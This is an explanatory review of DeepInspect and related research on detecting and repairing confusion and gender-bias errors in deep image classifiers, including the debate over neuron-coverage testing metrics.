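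For the pair "man" and "woman", Tian and colleagues looked for the third classes with the most bias. The COCO model associated skiing, snowboarding and surfing more closely with men, and they show three photographs of women it labeled as men. The imSitu model associated "inside" with women and "outside" with men, which they illustrate with a man it labeled as a woman and a woman it labeled as a man. They also write that this model often labels a man with a baby as a woman, and that "baby" is much closer to "woman" than to "man".

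Five photographs show that these mistakes happen, but not how often. The paper gives no error rates by gender, such as the share of female surfers labeled as men and of male surfers labeled as women. The researchers could have calculated these rates for COCO, since they had the gender labels.

The COCO finding is still plausible, because the training data lean the same way. *Men Also Like Shopping* takes the pictures that show an object with a man or a woman and calculates the share that show a man. Snowboards, boats and tennis rackets lean toward men, while knives, forks and spoons lean toward women. Models can exaggerate such patterns. In imSitu's training pictures of cooking, the cook is a woman about two-thirds of the time, but a model trained on them labeled the cook a woman 84% of the time.

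Unlike the bias score, this share has a direction. The bias score for man and woman with respect to "surfboard" is the same whichever of them is closer to it. The two distances show which one is closer, but the average over all third classes loses that information. The advantage of using the absolute value is that a link between men and skis can't cancel out a link between women and handbags in the average.

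Knowing which class is closer doesn't show which group is worse off. If a model keeps labeling female surfers as men, the confusion score for "man" and "surfboard" rises, even though the mislabeled people are women.

Confusion disparity also doesn't measure how often a model misgenders people. A multi-label model's confusion score for "man" and "surfboard" rises when the model labels a female surfer as a man, but also when it wrongly detects a man beside an empty surfboard on a beach. If the model lists only the surfboard and misses the woman, neither class's score changes.

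Zhong and colleagues later measured a disparity of 0.25 between men and women with respect to skis, before trying to repair it. This is large, but different combinations of mistakes could produce it, so it does not mean that the model misgendered a quarter of female skiers. For example, if the whole disparity came from pictures with skis but no man, the model would have added a man to about half of them, because the measure averages that rate with the rate for pictures with a man but no skis, which would be zero.

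Counting the labels that a model lists together is a simple alternative to examining its neurons for confusion errors, and it would work for bias too. *Men Also Like Shopping* counted labels this way in a model's predictions and compared the result with the training data to see whether the model had exaggerated the imbalance. Such a count also shows the direction of the association. Tian and colleagues did not compare the bias score with this kind of count either.

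### Sensitive attributes as inputs and as classes

Ray and her colleagues justify DeepInspect partly by arguing that earlier fairness tests don't work on images. They compare it with Themis, a tool that Galhotra, Brun and Meliou presented in *Fairness Testing* (2017). Themis generates an input, changes one characteristic and checks whether the output changes. For software that approves loans, it might submit two applications that are identical except for the applicant's race. The share of applications whose decision changes is a measure of discrimination. Like DeepInspect, Themis works without being given the correct answers, but it needs a description of valid inputs.

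Tian and colleagues object that Themis assumes the software receives the sensitive attribute as an input, whereas most models designed for fairness leave it out. An image classifier receives only pixels, and a tester can't easily change the gender of a person in a photograph without changing anything else. DeepInspect avoids this because it works with whatever pictures the customer has.

This is a real advantage, but DeepInspect instead needs the attribute among the model's output classes, which must include "man" and "woman". Themis also provides stronger evidence about causes, because its two applications differ only in race. DeepInspect finds that surfboards and men activate similar neurons, which could be due to the boards, the sea behind them or the wetsuits. Testing whether the board itself matters would require removing it from the picture and running the model again.

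The authors also argue that the distances help explain a model's errors, which a fairness score based only on its outputs does not. If "surfboard" is much closer to "man" than to "woman", a developer at least knows which association to investigate. They leave a fuller study of such explanations to future work. *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics* (2021) introduces DeepFAIT, a tool for identifying individual neurons related to race or gender in face classifiers. Most neurons had some relation to fairness, but only a small percentage had a strong one. If the same holds for DeepInspect's models, a distance that weights every neuron equally will dilute the contribution of the most informative ones.

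Because DeepInspect needs output classes, it also can't test subgroups such as the darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*. A customer could sort the pictures by skin color and compute a profile for each group, but that would require labeling the pictures, which the method is supposed to avoid.

VisCUIT is an interactive system that summarizes the subgroups on which an image classifier performs poorly, then shows which visual concepts activate the neurons that contribute to the errors. Its developers wanted to spare users from going through all the subgroups and specifying by hand which attributes to inspect.

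## Repairing the errors, and the study's place in reliability research

DeepInspect finds errors but doesn't fix them. Tian and colleagues piloted one simple repair on COCO. They downloaded 105 pictures from Google Images, each showing one object from a confused pair without the other, added them to the training data and retrained the model from scratch. Confusion fell from 0.23 to 0.16 between "baseball bat" and "baseball glove", and from 0.14 to 0.10 between "refrigerator" and "oven".

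Both scores fell by about 30%, which is a lot for 105 pictures in a training set of roughly 80,000. But the researchers, who call the results preliminary, did not retrain a second model without the new pictures for comparison. Retraining alone can change confusion scores a good deal. In the 2022 follow-up, Zhong and colleagues trained a finished COCO model for six more rounds without attempting a repair, and the average confusion of two pairs, person–bus and keyboard–mouse, rose from 0.201 to 0.227. Person–bus confusion hardly changed, so keyboard–mouse confusion must have risen from about 0.16 to 0.22, a change nearly as large as the pilot's improvement for bats and gloves.

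### Five repair methods

The follow-up compares five methods. Each gives extra weight to the classes that the user wants to fix, but at a different stage:

- Weighted sampling shows the network more pictures of those classes during further training.
- Weighted batch normalization gives those classes more influence over the averages that many networks use to rescale their activations.
- Weighted loss penalizes the network more heavily for the specific mistakes that the user wants to remove.
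- Distance-based training rewards the network for moving the profiles of two confused classes apart or, for a bias error, for making two classes equally distant from the third.
- Output reweighting leaves the network alone and multiplies its scores for those classes by a number below 1 when it predicts them.

The first four methods require further training on labeled images. Output reweighting needs only the model's scores, so it is the only method that DeepInspect's customer could apply without labels, though the customer would need some labels to decide how strongly to apply it.

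Zhong's team tested the methods on six combinations of model and dataset. The table shows the results for one confusion error and one bias error in the two versions of COCO. The fairest baseline is "further training only", because four of the methods also involve further training.

| Method | Person–bus confusion | Mean average precision of the person–bus model | Man–woman–skis disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
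| None (original model) | 0.238 | 66.0% | 0.252 |
| Further training only | 0.233 | 66.1% | 0.250 |
| Weighted sampling | 0.262 | 66.1% | 0.244 |
| Weighted batch normalization | 0.188 | 66.2% | 0.177 |
| Weighted loss | 0.124 | 66.1% | 0.137 |
| Distance-based training | 0.008 | 66.0% | 0.131 |
| Output reweighting | 0.116 | 66.0% | 0 |

Weighted loss nearly halved both errors while barely reducing overall precision. It cut the disparity between "person" and "clock" with respect to "bus" from 0.231 to 0.124, almost exactly matching the fall in person–bus confusion. One would expect this if the two errors were the same fault.

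The overall precision is an average over 80 classes, so it can barely change even when one class gets much worse. If precision for "bus" fell by 8 percentage points, the average would fall by only 0.1 points.

Weighted sampling is the method most like the pilot, yet it made person–bus confusion worse, probably because it repeats existing pictures, including those that show people and buses together. The pilot instead added new pictures that showed each object alone. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a shortage of examples did not cause the confusion.

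### Does moving profiles apart reduce confusion?

Distance-based training also tests the idea behind DeepInspect. If similar activation profiles cause confusion, forcing them apart should reduce it. Tian (2020) proposed this kind of repair in *Repairing Confusion and Bias Errors for DNN-Based Image Classifiers*, a student research competition entry.

The original profile distance can't be used directly in training. It counts a neuron as either active or inactive, so a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the distance unchanged and gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. The 2022 version replaces each neuron's firing frequency with its average output, which changes smoothly. For a confused pair a and b, the network then minimizes

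ρ × (ordinary training loss) − (1 − ρ) × distance(a, b)

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. A lower ρ puts more emphasis on separating the two classes and less on classifying images correctly.

Compared with further training alone, this reduced confusion in four of the six settings. The reduction was large for person–bus but small for cat–dog in two CIFAR-10 models (0.099 to 0.089, and 0.063 to 0.057). Confusion between "woman" and "handbag" rose from 0.039 to 0.073. In a third CIFAR-10 model, VGG-11, cat–dog confusion rose from 0.076 to 0.091 and overall accuracy fell from 92% to 74%.

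These results give the idea some support. Separating the profiles often helps a network tell the classes apart, but not reliably. This fits the earlier objection that a distance that weights every neuron equally can change even when the neurons that matter to the decision do not.

### Errors that move elsewhere

Output reweighting eliminated the man–woman–skis disparity, but the model did not necessarily get better at recognizing women on skis. The method reduces the scores whenever the model lists skis together with a man or a woman, and here it halved them. Since scores can't exceed 1, halved scores can't exceed 0.5. If the model lists a class only when its score is above 0.5, as is usual, it will never again list skis together with either gender. This makes the disparity zero, but the model also loses every correct answer that includes both "woman" and "skis".

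The same problem could affect any repair of a multi-label model, because the confusion score counts only wrong joint predictions. A model that never lists "person" and "bus" together gets the best possible score, zero, even though it fails on every picture of someone boarding a bus. Reporting how often the repaired models still recognize both objects in such pictures would show whether the repairs have this problem. Zhong and colleagues do offer at least some sign of real improvement from weighted loss, a picture of a woman on skis whom the original model labeled as a man and the repaired model labeled correctly.

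In a single-label model, reweighting the outputs can replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose a model scores a picture of a cat as 0.5 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.1 for "frog". Multiplying the first two scores by 0.1 leaves 0.05, 0.03 and 0.1, so the answer changes from "dog" to "frog", which reduces cat–dog confusion but leaves the answer wrong.

This happened in practice with VGG-11, and the authors conclude that there is "no free lunch". Output reweighting lowered cat–dog confusion from 0.081 in the original model to 0.053, but cats and dogs were more often confused with other classes, and overall accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.6%. Weighted batch normalization had a similar effect. Distance-based training stopped the model from labeling dogs as cats altogether, but the model labeled more cats as dogs and more pictures of other classes as dogs or frogs.

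Such a trade can still be worthwhile. A developer would accept more confusion between dog breeds to stop a photo app from labeling people as gorillas. But after a repair, a customer should check all the pairs again, not just the one the developer fixed.

### Tests that count active neurons

DeepInspect grew out of an earlier approach to testing, borrowed from ordinary software. Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run, since a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never reaches. In 2017, DeepXplore applied this idea to neural networks by measuring neuron coverage. It alters images to activate more neurons and keeps those that at least one of several similar networks gets wrong. Ray and Yuchi Tian then helped create DeepTest, which uses neuron coverage to guide changes to road images and checks how they affect the steering angle that a self-driving car's network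 predicts. DeepGauge added five finer measures, such as how much of each neuron's normal output range the tests cover.

Tian and colleagues checked whether such measures can distinguish classes. For each class, they calculated the share of neurons that each picture activated, then compared classes in pairs. The differences were small or negligible for about 79% of pairs in COCO and 58% in CIFAR-100. DeepGauge's measures did little better. On one of them, 52 of COCO's 80 classes scored between 0.31 and 0.32.

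This is a good reason to record which neurons fire and not just how many. A cow and a car could each activate 30% of a network's neurons without sharing any. But neuron coverage was not designed to separate classes, so its failure to do so is weak evidence about its value for its original purpose. The authors also conclude that DeepInspect separates classes better, although they tested it differently, by correlating profile distances with how often labels appear together.

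### The dispute over neuron coverage

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) questioned whether neuron coverage served its original purpose either. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, they modified two standard adversarial attacks to also activate more neurons. They generated 2,095 sets of 100 test inputs and checked whether sets with higher coverage caused more errors. Only 2 of 64 correlations were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make images look less natural and to skew the networks' outputs toward particular classes.

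The researchers' figures for finding errors support the claim that coverage has no dependable relationship with success, which is weaker than their conclusion that raising coverage makes tests worse. At every activation threshold above zero, the average correlation for each attack was between −0.08 and 0.09. The attacks' success rate did fall from 65% to 35% as the researchers put more emphasis on coverage, but an attack with a second goal will naturally do worse at its first. The researchers "do not claim that NC is useless" and warn mainly against making it the goal when generating tests.

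Some of the early evidence for coverage can be explained by the size of the test sets. Researchers had added adversarial images to a test set, seen coverage rise, and inferred that coverage reflects the ability to expose errors. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, repeated this with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and one of DeepGauge's measures. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage from 58.5% to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images raised it to 64.5%. When they kept test set size constant, measures that count active parts of a network generally did not track how many errors the tests exposed. Measures of how far a network's behavior departs from its behavior on the training data did better, and one of them tracked errors on more than half of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

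Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, reached a similarly critical result with nine models. Images that raised coverage were no more useful for retraining than images that didn't, and a coverage-guided tool found fewer errors than standard attacks. But the tool found errors that training on the attack images did not fix.

Researchers are still arguing about neuron coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen measures proposed between 2017 and 2024. One of the most prominent, NLC, measures how widely neurons' outputs vary instead of using activation thresholds. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues point out that adding tests can lower the NLC score. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance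 is 100. Adding tests that produce 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set still includes the original tests. NLC's creators avoid this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests.

The most favorable recent evidence for coverage measures comes from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on language models. The measures tracked the diversity of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and the balance between categories in 30. But inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise. Coverage may therefore help a tester notice that a test set is too uniform, but it gives very little indication of whether the tests will expose errors.

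### Whether the criticism applies to DeepInspect

Most of the criticism of neuron coverage does not apply to DeepInspect. DeepInspect does not generate images or try to activate more neurons, so the finding that doing so produces poor tests is not directly relevant. Adding images can raise or lower a neuron's firing frequency, but this does not matter because nobody uses the profile of these frequencies to decide when to stop testing. Tian and colleagues call their method a "novel neuron-coverage metric", but the distance between profiles measures similarity rather than coverage.

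DeepInspect is closer to the measures that did better in the study by Chen and colleagues. One of these also uses Euclidean distances between activations, including the distance to the nearest training image of another class. This is mildly encouraging for DeepInspect, but those measures compare individual images with the training data, while it compares whole classes with each other.

Chen's team calculated them from the last hidden layer alone, because earlier work had found that later layers tend to be more useful for testing. DeepInspect gives every layer's neurons equal weight. Profiles from only the later layers might do better, especially on ImageNet, where a baseline using only the last layer's weights was better at finding the worst confusion errors. The 2020 paper does not report trying this, though it would be easy to do.

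DeepInspect shares one weakness with neuron coverage, its dependence on the activation threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues rescaled the outputs in each layer to run from 0 to 1 before measuring activation. Across the eight networks in their study, the original test images activated an average of 86% of neurons at a threshold of 0, but 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75. DeepInspect's definition doesn't include rescaling, so using the same threshold for every network is riskier.

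### Later tools with related aims

DeepFAIT, the 2021 tool for face classifiers, is closer to neuron coverage than DeepInspect is. It measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the neurons most related to race or gender, whereas DeepInspect uses all the neurons and can compare any of the model's classes.

GRAPHIC, the method in *The Confusion is Real*, is meant more for understanding confusion than for finding it. Its tables of mix-ups cover different layers and stages of training, so a developer can see where and when a network learns to separate two classes. They also show which class was mistaken for which, unlike DeepInspect's distance. Using GRAPHIC, the researchers found that a network relied on seasonal colors to distinguish tree species, a problem that more varied pictures could fix. Another advantage is that GRAPHIC's simple classifiers learn which neurons matter for telling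 classes apart. But the method needs true labels, which DeepInspect's customer lacks.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that needs neither labels nor access to neurons. Given a vision model and something for it to recognize, the agent uses a language model to guess which features of a picture affect the vision model's score. It then generates or edits pictures to test the guess, and revises the guess if the scores don't fit. The agent found that CLIP, a widely used vision model, recognizes teachers partly by their classrooms, and that a version of the object detector YOLOv8 for self-driving cars relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

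Such an agent could check whether the surfboard itself leads a model to label female surfers as men. It could also examine features outside the model's classes, such as skin color. But it investigates one target at a time, and an edited picture may differ from the original in unintended ways. DeepInspect can rank thousands of class pairs from ordinary pictures, so its rankings could be used to choose which associations the agent tests.

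No published study appears to have independently replicated DeepInspect's results or compared it directly with any of these tools, so the evidence for its accuracy still comes from the people who built it. Ray's laboratory, ARiSE Lab, now focuses mainly on AI for writing and checking code. Its *Trustworthy and Robust AI Systems* page lists finding and repairing confusion and bias errors as one of five directions in its work on reliable AI.
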